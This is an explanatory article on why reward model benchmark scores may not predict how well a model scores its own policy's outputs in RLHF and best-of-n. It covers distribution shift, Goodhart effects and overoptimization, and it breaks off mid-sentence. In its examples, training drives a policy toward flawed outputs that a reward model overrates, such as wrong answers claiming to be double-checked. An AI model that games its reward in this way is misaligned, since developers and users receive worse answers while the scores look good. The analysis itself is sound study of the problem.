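# Why reward model benchmark scores may not hold for the outputs of the policy being trained

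## What does a reward model do, and what does a benchmark of one measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models need such a score because they have no formula for much of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness or good judgment, and a training run produces too many responses for people to grade. So people label a limited number of responses, the reward model learns from the labels, and developers use its scores in place of human judgment.

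Before relying on a reward model, developers usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with labeled responses. In use, the reward model scores responses from the policy, the language model being trained. Other language models wrote most of the benchmark's responses, so a good benchmark result may not carry over to the policy's responses.

A geometry question from the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) can serve as an example throughout. A triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. What kind of triangle is it? The correct response works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. One of the wrong responses states that 80° is greater than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

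### Learning from pairs

The usual training data are preference pairs: a prompt, a better response and a worse one. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, written $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the labels. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

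$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the formula can be read as describing a noisy labeller, who sometimes picks the worse response but does so less often as the gap in scores widens.

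Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, it minimizes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the acute answer 2.0 and the obtuse answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers the acute answer, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, and training raises the acute answer's score relative to the obtuse answer's much more strongly. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

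The probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would fit the triangle label as well as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

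A generative reward model is a language model that receives written instructions for judging, the user's question and usually two responses, then writes a short comparison that ends in a verdict. On the triangle question, it might write that 80° is less than 90° and pick the acute answer. Some generative reward models rate one response at a time. When the model compares pairs instead, its verdict must be converted to a number before it can serve as a training reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) both do this with a tournament, in which the policy writes a group of responses, the reward model judges them in pairs, and each response's reward depends on how it fares. Benchmarks cover both kinds of reward model, and three of the five highest scorers that Malik and colleagues list are language models acting as judges.

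### Choosing responses and training on them

The simpler of the two main uses is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt when they tested reward models this way.

In an invented example with n = 4 on the triangle question, the reward model gives 2.0 to "acute and scalene", 1.4 to an answer that says "acute" but then calls the triangle isosceles, 0.5 to "obtuse", and 0.1 to an answer that breaks off halfway. The isosceles answer is wrong and its score is too high, but this doesn't affect the result here because best-of-n returns only the top-scoring answer.

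Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to change the policy itself. It normally begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. With that starting policy written as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy in training as $\pi_\theta$, the goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

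The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses to the training prompts $S$. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. If training has made the acute answer four times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is about 0.07, which is small next to a score of 2.0. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) still calls the penalty crucial, because without it the policy's text loses coherence. Lambert notes that many developers now switch the penalty off when training on reasoning tasks, where an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model.

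Training runs in a loop. The current policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores them, while a frozen copy of the starting policy supplies the probabilities for the penalty. An update to the policy's weights then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch, and the loop may repeat for thousands of batches.

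The mistake about the isosceles answer does matter in RLHF, because RLHF can learn from every score in the group and not only from which response scores highest, as best-of-n does. The four scores average 1.0, so an algorithm that compares each response with the average will make the isosceles answer more likely along with the correct one.

Several algorithms carry out the update, and four of them recur in the experiments on reward models:

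- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional model to predict the reward to expect at each point in a response, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group, expresses each score as a distance from the group's mean in standard deviations, and keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update.
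- Online DPO (direct preference optimization) has the current policy write responses, ranks them with a reward model or another judge, and trains the policy directly on the resulting pairs.

The original, offline form of DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, so it needs neither fresh responses nor a separate reward model. In the four methods listed, the responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it, but the labels used to train the reward model are usually older. *D2PO* (2024) describes standard RLHF as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences, which developers usually collect on responses from a fixed source such as the starting policy. Training then relies on the reward model's scores remaining accurate as the policy changes.

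### What accuracy refers to

Most reward model benchmarks report accuracy. On a pair, the reward model succeeds if it gives the better response the higher score, and accuracy is the share of pairs on which it succeeds. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the definition out for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\} \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

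Here $r_G$ is the reference reward, which the experiment treats as true. It comes from human votes, an answer key, or sometimes a stronger reward model. Accuracy on a benchmark is the average over its prompts. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that separates the acute answer from the obtuse one by 1.5 points gets the same credit as one that separates them by 0.01 points.

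Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when a benchmark compares pairs of responses. Most RewardBench 2 items instead have one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. (A small set of questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has its own scoring rule.) A result of 55% is barely better than chance on pairs, but more than twice the chance level on items with four responses.

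In the definition, $D$ is the distribution that the pairs of responses come from, and a reward model's accuracy is undefined without it. Suppose that a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer contains a blunder like "80° is greater than 90°", but only 60% when the error is subtle, as in the isosceles answer. On a test set with nine blunders for every subtle error, its accuracy is 91.5%. If the policy is a stronger model that makes nine subtle errors for every blunder, the same reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's responses, one right and one wrong, is 63.5%.

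A reward model's accuracy depends on which responses it scores. A benchmark uses a fixed set, the benchmark responses, which come mostly from a pool of other models (20 of them in RewardBench 2). In training, the reward model scores on-policy outputs, which are the responses the policy itself writes, at the start of training or later. Razin and colleagues point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only these outputs, and only on the training prompts, so the benchmark's estimate of accuracy may mislead if either differs substantially from the benchmark's material. Best-of-n, where users supply the prompts and the policy writes the responses, has a milder form of the same problem because the policy doesn't change.

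In RLHF the policy moves, and the reward model helps to decide where. The objective above has a known solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy takes the starting policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. With $\beta = 1$, the 1.5-point gap between the acute and the obtuse answer multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 4.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. Training only approximates this policy, because computing it exactly for a language model would require a sum over every possible response. Training still shifts the policy's outputs toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses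 that it overrates. Carrying this too far leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the reference reward stalls or falls. Two reward models used to train the same starting policy will end up scoring different sets of responses, so no collection fixed in advance can match both.

Preference learning fits a reward model to comparisons, and a benchmark tests it on comparisons, but RLHF uses it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch alone may lead to suboptimal policies.

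### Why developers use benchmark scores anyway

The direct way to find out whether a reward model trains good policies is to train a policy with it and evaluate the result. Doing that for every candidate takes a lot of compute and work. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory at once: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the model that predicts rewards. Each run also has settings to tune. By contrast, running a benchmark only requires scoring a few thousand stored responses with the reward model. Malik and colleagues, whose stated aim is to spare developers full downstream experiments, tested 113 reward models with best-of-n but ran PPO with only 17, partly because PPO is awkward to set up when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently.

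Scoring a reward model on a benchmark takes less compute than training a policy with it, but this is useful only if the score predicts how well the trained policy performs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the relationship between benchmark scores and policy performance as poorly understood.

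## How do benchmark responses differ from the outputs of a policy in training?

Four general-purpose benchmarks show whose responses developers have been testing reward models on.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took most of its pairs from existing test sets. In the easiest chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better response and Alpaca 7B, a small model from early 2023, wrote the worse one. Other chat pairs compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, or Tulu 2 70B with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022. In many of the safety pairs, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mistral 7B, wrote the harmful answers.

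*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a single model, GPT-4o, to generate nearly all of its responses. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collected responses from 14 models chosen to span public leaderboards from top to bottom. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues) used a different selection from its 20 models for each subject.

| Benchmark | Models that wrote the responses | Dates of the models | Where the wrong or worse responses come from |
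|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (March 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 70B, Alpaca 7B and more than 30 others; people wrote the correct math solutions | 2022 to 2023 | Weaker models, an uncensored model, buggy code, answers to altered questions |
| RM-Bench (October 2024) | GPT-4o; an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B for harmful answers | 2024 | Injected errors in chat; repeated sampling in math and code |
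| RMB (October 2024) | 14 models, from Llama 2 7B Chat to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini | 2023 to August 2024 | Responses that GPT-4 rated lower, mostly from a different model |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 20 models, from Llama 2 7B Chat to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2023 to late 2024 | Natural errors in math and instruction following; natural and prompted errors in factuality and safety |

### Older and often weaker models

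The models used in RewardBench 2 were released between July 2023 (Llama 2 7B Chat) and the autumn of 2024. The leading public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are about two years newer than the most recent of these, and their developers are presumably training successors. These newer models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, while a typical RewardBench 2 response answers one question in a few paragraphs.

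The gap between benchmark responses and policy outputs is much smaller when the policy is a small open model. Malik and colleagues started their own PPO runs from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a close relative of two models in their pool. An experiment with such a policy can test many things about how benchmark scores transfer, but not the effect of two years of progress in models.

The strength of the models that write a benchmark's responses matters as well as their age, because a benchmark needs wrong answers and strong models write fewer of them. When Malik and colleagues collected responses to safety questions, the vast majority of recent models refused when they should, so the team added models with weak safeguards and used system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question) to get other models to comply. One question asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun,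 and the wrong responses list the parts. A recent model would seldom write that without such a system prompt, so a reward model scoring its outputs would seldom need to reject that kind of response.

The same problem affected their choice of a model for best-of-n. They tried stronger instruction-tuned models, but too many of the 16 responses were correct to separate good reward models from bad ones, so they settled on the weaker Tulu 3 8B SFT. Errors are easiest to collect from models that make many of them, but a strong policy makes fewer, and there is no reason to expect its errors to look like Alpaca's.

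### Two writers in one pair

During RLHF, the responses being compared all come from one model, the policy. In most of RewardBench's chat pairs, they come from two models, and in the pairs drawn from AlpacaEval, a chat evaluation, the same model's response is always the preferred one. For example, Llama 2 Chat 70B's response is always preferred to Guanaco 13B's. A reward model that had only learned to recognize the stronger model's style could get all of those pairs right without judging the content. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for this reason, so they had GPT-4o write both responses in each pair. Lambert and colleagues removed the most obvious cue, length, from the Llama and Guanaco pairs by choosing two models whose responses have nearly equal average lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters), but other differences in style remain.

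Some evidence suggests that reward models respond to which model wrote a text. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the Llama and Qwen reward models likewise favored their own families. The effect was slight but statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues noticed something similar when they ran best-of-n on responses from several models, and they left large models out of the mixture because the reward models tended to favor one particular model. This kind of bias can decide a comparison between two models' responses, but it has less influence when the policy wrote every candidate.

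The one direct test gives little support to the idea that a benchmark should take all the responses to a prompt from one model. For the factuality subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues built some versions in which a single model wrote all four responses to a question, and others in which they drew the responses at random from the whole pool. They found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores on the versions also correlated at more than 0.85, so a reward model that did well on one version generally did well on the others.

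A likely explanation is that mixing responses from different models does harm mainly when knowing which model wrote a response reveals which response is better, as it always does in the Llama and Guanaco pairs. In the factuality subset, a model can answer one question correctly and the next incorrectly, so recognizing the writer helps much less. The test is also limited because the single model in each item came from the pool and was not a policy being trained with the reward model.

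Even the same model can write different responses for a benchmark than it would as a policy, because the sampling temperature may differ. Zhou and colleagues generated RMB's responses at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0.2 it nearly always picks the most likely words. When the team tested reward models with best-of-n, they sampled at 1.0, because choosing among several responses is only useful if the responses differ. The reward model then also has to score less likely responses, which are rare in a low-temperature benchmark.

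### Human solutions in RewardBench's math pairs

RewardBench's math subset is the clearest example of a benchmark where knowing who wrote a response is enough to tell whether it is correct. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the subset's correct and incorrect solutions differ in form as well as in correctness. Lambert and colleagues' description of the data supports this, since each of the 447 pairs sets a reference solution written by a person against an incorrect solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

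People skip steps that a language model spells out. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model can therefore take a shortcut and prefer the shorter solution. On the triangle question, a person might write "All angles are under 90° and no two are equal, so it is acute and scalene", while a model works through six numbered steps and ends at "obtuse". A reward model that favored short solutions would get this right without checking the angles. One that favored thorough explanations might get it wrong even if it could check the mathematics. Neither result would carry over to a policy's outputs, where the right and wrong solutions are all machine-written.

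The subset makes up half of RewardBench's reasoning score and about a ninth of the overall score, so the flaw matters to anyone choosing a reward model from the leaderboard. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, suggests that the difference in style may partly explain why reward models exceed 95% accuracy on these pairs.

Kim and colleagues' replacement, RewardMATH, has GPT-4 rewrite the human solution step by step and compares it with nine wrong solutions from various models. Most reward models score around 30% or lower on it. The rewriting can't explain the whole drop, because going from one wrong solution to nine also lowers the chance level from 50% to 10%.

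The 2025 paper separates the two changes. It measures how far the scores of 14 reward models diverged from actual correctness as best-of-n selection grew stronger, up to n = 1,024, then checks how well accuracy on different test sets tracked this measure of overoptimization. One comparison used a 7B math model as the policy and one wrong solution per problem, drawn at random from various models. Accuracy explained 25% of the variation in overoptimization between reward models when people had written the correct solutions, and 82% after GPT-4o rewrote them. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the figures were 22% and 60%. Fourteen reward models are too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but accuracy tracked overoptimization better after the rewriting for every source of wrong solutions tested.

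The same comparison gives another reason to doubt that using responses from a single model is always better. The figure was 50% when the wrong solutions all came from Gemma 2 27B, 68% when they all came from Qwen1.5 7B, and 82% when they came from the mixture. Kim and colleagues recommend drawing on a wide range of models. However, neither Gemma nor Qwen was the policy in these experiments, so the result shows that a mixture can do better than an arbitrary single model, but not whether it would do better than the policy itself.

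### Errors made to order

A policy in training makes mistakes unprompted, whereas benchmark builders often have to prompt models to make them. For the factuality subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had models answer each question with and without an added system prompt telling them to make subtle factual errors. For RM-Bench's chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into its own correct answers.

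Malik and colleagues built three versions of the factuality subset, with rejected responses that contained only natural errors, only prompted errors, or both. Reward models found the version with only natural errors hardest, which suggested to the team that reward models are good at detecting prompted errors. One plausible reason is that a language model makes natural errors when it assigns them a high probability, and a reward model built from a similar language model may also treat them as likely. This wouldn't apply to prompted errors, which the language model makes because it was asked to.

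This is fairly direct evidence that accuracy on prompted errors overstates accuracy on the errors a policy makes. The final subset still contains 269 items with prompted errors, along with 213 with natural ones, because using only natural errors would have left too few questions.

Errors that a model is prompted to make can be hard to spot. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two short explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ in one word. The correct one says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model gave the correct one 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

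Other errors in these benchmarks are even less like what a policy would produce. For the "focus" subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the user's question, then used answers to the altered question as the wrong responses. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response discusses the long-term environmental effects. Similar methods produced 319 of the 456 pairs in RewardBench's hard chat section. These examples are a useful test of whether a reward model takes the question into account, but a competent policy is unlikely to answer a different question.

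The math and code parts of RM-Bench come closest to the conditions of RLHF. Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly at a temperature of 1.0, checked each response against an answer key or unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect response per problem. The errors are natural and both responses come from the same model, but in RLHF they would come from the policy being trained.

### Prompts chosen for a test

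Benchmark prompts differ from training prompts too. RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly reuse questions from public evaluations such as AlpacaEval and the MATH problem set. RMB and RewardBench 2 rely largely on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from previously unpublished conversations, and Malik and colleagues removed any overlap with 20 common evaluations. This keeps the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later run on the trained policy, but it does not make the prompts more similar to those used in a particular training run.

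One RewardBench 2 prompt is a request for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. A team training a policy to repair large codebases would learn little from a reward model's accuracy on that prompt, even if the policy had written all four responses to it.

The way builders filter prompts also ties a benchmark to the models of its time. Zhou and colleagues dropped the helpfulness prompts that Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, already handled well. Liu and colleagues could keep a math or code problem only if GPT-4o solved it on some attempts but not others. A stronger policy may solve nearly all of those problems every time, leaving few errors for the reward model to catch. The policy's errors would then be on harder problems that the benchmark lacks.

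### A fixed set and a moving policy

Newer responses, which Zhou and colleagues say they are prepared to add to RMB, would reduce some of these differences. But a benchmark's responses stay the same throughout a training run, while the policy changes with every update. Even responses sampled from the policy just before training, like the 128,000 that LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* collected, match its outputs only at the start of a run.

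The triangle question shows how the mix of responses can shift. Suppose that the starting policy gives the correct answer half the time, the isosceles answer 30% of the time and the obtuse answer 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 as before. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies each share by $e^{r/0.5}$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

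| Answer | Share at the start | Share for the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acute and scalene (correct) | 50% | 83% |
| Acute and isosceles (wrong) | 30% | 15% |
| Obtuse (wrong) | 20% | 2% |

By the end of training, the policy gives both wrong answers less often. But the isosceles answer has gone from 60% of the wrong answers to 90%, because the reward model scores it almost as highly as the correct one. In a test set sampled at the start, only 60% of the wrong answers would be isosceles, so the set would underrepresent the error that the reward model is worst at penalizing.

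## Why can a reward model that passes the benchmark misjudge the policy's outputs?

The same reward model can rank benchmark responses well and a policy's outputs badly. The policy's outputs may be harder to tell apart than the benchmark responses. They may also contain a kind of error that the benchmark responses lack, and both best-of-n sampling and training can make a rare error common.

### Close calls between similar responses

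When twenty language models of different sizes and ages answer the same question, their answers can range from excellent to useless. Sixteen answers from one policy usually differ much less in quality, so the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus random noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that the noise does not depend on the quality. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the quality and $t$ that of the noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the accuracy under these assumptions as an integral and evaluate it numerically, but it also has an exact solution:

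$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right).$$

The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the score difference has the same sign as the quality difference. The correlation between these differences is $s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and the formula gives the probability that two normal variables with mean zero and that correlation have the same sign.

As an invented example, suppose a reward model has noise $t = 1$. Its accuracy is 85% on responses from varied models, where the spread in quality is $s = 2$, and 65% on samples from one policy, where $s = 0.5$. The reward model is equally noisy in both cases, but its accuracy is lower on the policy's samples because they are closer in quality.

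A developer choosing between reward models can still pick the better one despite a drop like this. A second reward model with noise $t = 1.5$ would score 80% on the varied responses and 60% on the policy's, so it would rank below the first on both. The order can reverse if a model's noise differs between the two sets. Suppose the first reward model owes part of its benchmark result to recognizing the stronger models' style, so that its noise rises to 2 on responses from a single policy. Its accuracy on those responses would then be 58%, below the second model's 60%.

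Noise also makes high scores overstate quality. Under the same assumptions, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that each extra point of score raises a response's expected quality by only $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$ points. In the example with $t = 1$, this fraction is 0.8 for the varied responses and 0.2 for the policy's. If best-of-n finds a response that scores 2 points above average, its expected quality is 1.6 points above average for the varied responses and 0.4 for the policy's.

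This effect is known as regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. When the noise is normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so regressional Goodhart can explain why a policy improves less than its scores suggest, but not why it gets worse.

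### Selection finds rare errors

A policy can get worse if the reward model badly misjudges a few of the policy's outputs. In another invented example, the reward model scores a flawed 1% of the policy's outputs above all the others. These might be wrong answers that end with "I have double-checked this result". The reward model correctly ranks all pairs of the other outputs.

On random pairs of the policy's outputs, the reward model errs only when exactly one of the two has the flaw. This happens in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%, of pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. On a benchmark whose responses never have the flaw, its accuracy is 100%. But best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n samples has the flaw, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$:

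| n | KL divergence from the policy | Chance that the selected response has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% |

The middle column uses the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, in nats. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off as $n$ grows, which can happen when the policy often produces the same top-scoring response and further samples change little.

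A small KL divergence gives little protection against a rare flaw. If 1% of the original policy's responses have the flaw, a policy that wrote only flawed responses could be as little as $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the original. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with n as high as 60,000, which is about 10 nats from the original policy.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the policy's outputs, ranked by score. If two reward models are equally good except in the 1% of outputs that each scores highest, the expected quality of the responses they select can differ by at most 15% of the full range of quality at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. The table has the same percentages, so a flaw that makes a perfect response worthless does the maximum damage the proof allows.

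Real errors vary in size, and the result of best-of-n at large n depends on how common the largest ones are. Gui and colleagues assume that quality has an upper limit and that noise is independent of quality. With normally distributed noise, quality keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace noise, in which large errors are more common, it levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are more common still, it eventually falls back to the policy's average, because extreme scores are then almost unrelated to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that if the noise follows a power law and has a thicker tail than quality does, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs.

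Normal noise can also cause a decline if bad responses have noisier scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average, best-of-2 is better than a single sample. But if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the highest of many scores will eventually belong to a wrong answer. The wrong answers catch up at roughly the number of samples $n^\star$ for which

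$$\log n^\star = \frac{g^2}{2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 1.5 points higher than wrong ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer is 80%, and the formula gives an $n^\star$ of about 90. A second reward model, with a gap of 1.18 points and a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer, is also 80% accurate, but with this model best-of-n keeps improving however large n becomes. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would give the two models the same score.

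There is less evidence that reward models in use have such bad tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs with extreme scores and found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 stored responses per prompt from four policies. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was no worse than the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, where selecting with the reward model InternLM2-7B reduced the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

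Gui and colleagues also found that ordinary accuracy predicted where limiting n helps about as well as their measure of the tail did. This weakens the case that accuracy misses such failures, at least for n up to 32. However, they measured accuracy on the policies' own responses to the same tasks, and a benchmark may include neither those responses nor those tasks. Their data also provide little evidence about flaws that appear once in thousands of responses, which would matter mostly at much larger n.

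### Training makes high-scoring outputs more common

RLHF goes further than best-of-n, because it changes how likely the policy is to write each output. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, and the proof is short. For a single prompt, let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, so that $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective for any policy $\pi$ can then be rewritten as

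$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Multiplying probabilities in this way is called exponential tilting.

To continue the invented example, suppose that flawed outputs score 1 point above the rest, and that all other differences in score are too small to matter. The reward model still ranks a pair correctly when both responses have the flaw or neither does. After ideal training, the results are:

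| Penalty coefficient β | Share of outputs with the flaw | Accuracy on random pairs of the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99% |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, accuracy falls almost to chance. At 0.1 it returns to 99%, but only because nearly every output has the flaw, so few pairs contain one response with it and one without. A developer who tested the reward model only on outputs from the end of this run would measure high accuracy even though nearly all of the policy's outputs were flawed.

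Actual training reaches these shares only approximately, because it can reinforce only what the policy writes during the run. A flaw with a starting probability of one in a billion would probably never appear, while one that starts at 1% would appear thousands of times.

### How much error can carry over

The same reasoning gives a limit on how far accuracy can fall. Let $z$ be a pair of responses, and let $e(z)$ be 1 if the reward model misranks the pair and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities of drawing that pair from the tested responses and from the policy's outputs. The error rate on the new pairs is

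$$\sum_z p_{\text{new}}(z)\,e(z) = \sum_z p_{\text{old}}(z)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(z)}{p_{\text{old}}(z)}\,e(z) \;\le\; \left(\max_z \frac{p_{\text{new}}(z)}{p_{\text{old}}(z)}\right)\sum_z p_{\text{old}}(z)\,e(z).$$

The error rate on new pairs is therefore at most the error rate on old pairs times the largest density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any pair has become more common. If no pair has become more than three times as common and the old error rate is 5%, the new one is at most 15%. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio, between the desired policy's behavior and the data, to measure how poorly a dataset covers that policy.

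The bound is useful only when the ratio is small, and training can quickly make it large. In the row with β = 0.2, each flawed output has become 60 times as likely, so a pair of flawed outputs is 3,600 times as likely. Multiplying the original 2% error by 3,600 gives a bound of 7,200%, which rules out no possible error rate.

With a benchmark, the bound usually guarantees nothing, even before training starts. If the policy writes a response that isn't in the benchmark, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Counting every response that the benchmark's models could have written helps little. Suppose a response is 400 tokens long and the policy gives each token, on average, twice the probability that the benchmark's model does. The ratio for that response is $2^{400}$, a number with 121 digits. Benchmark accuracy can still carry over to the policy's outputs, but only if the reward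 model treats new responses much like similar ones in the benchmark. The bound can't show whether it does, so that has to be measured.

The maximum is a pessimistic measure because one unusual response can determine it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, mostly use an average instead. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response, meaning the gap between its score and the reference reward. For a new policy $\pi$,

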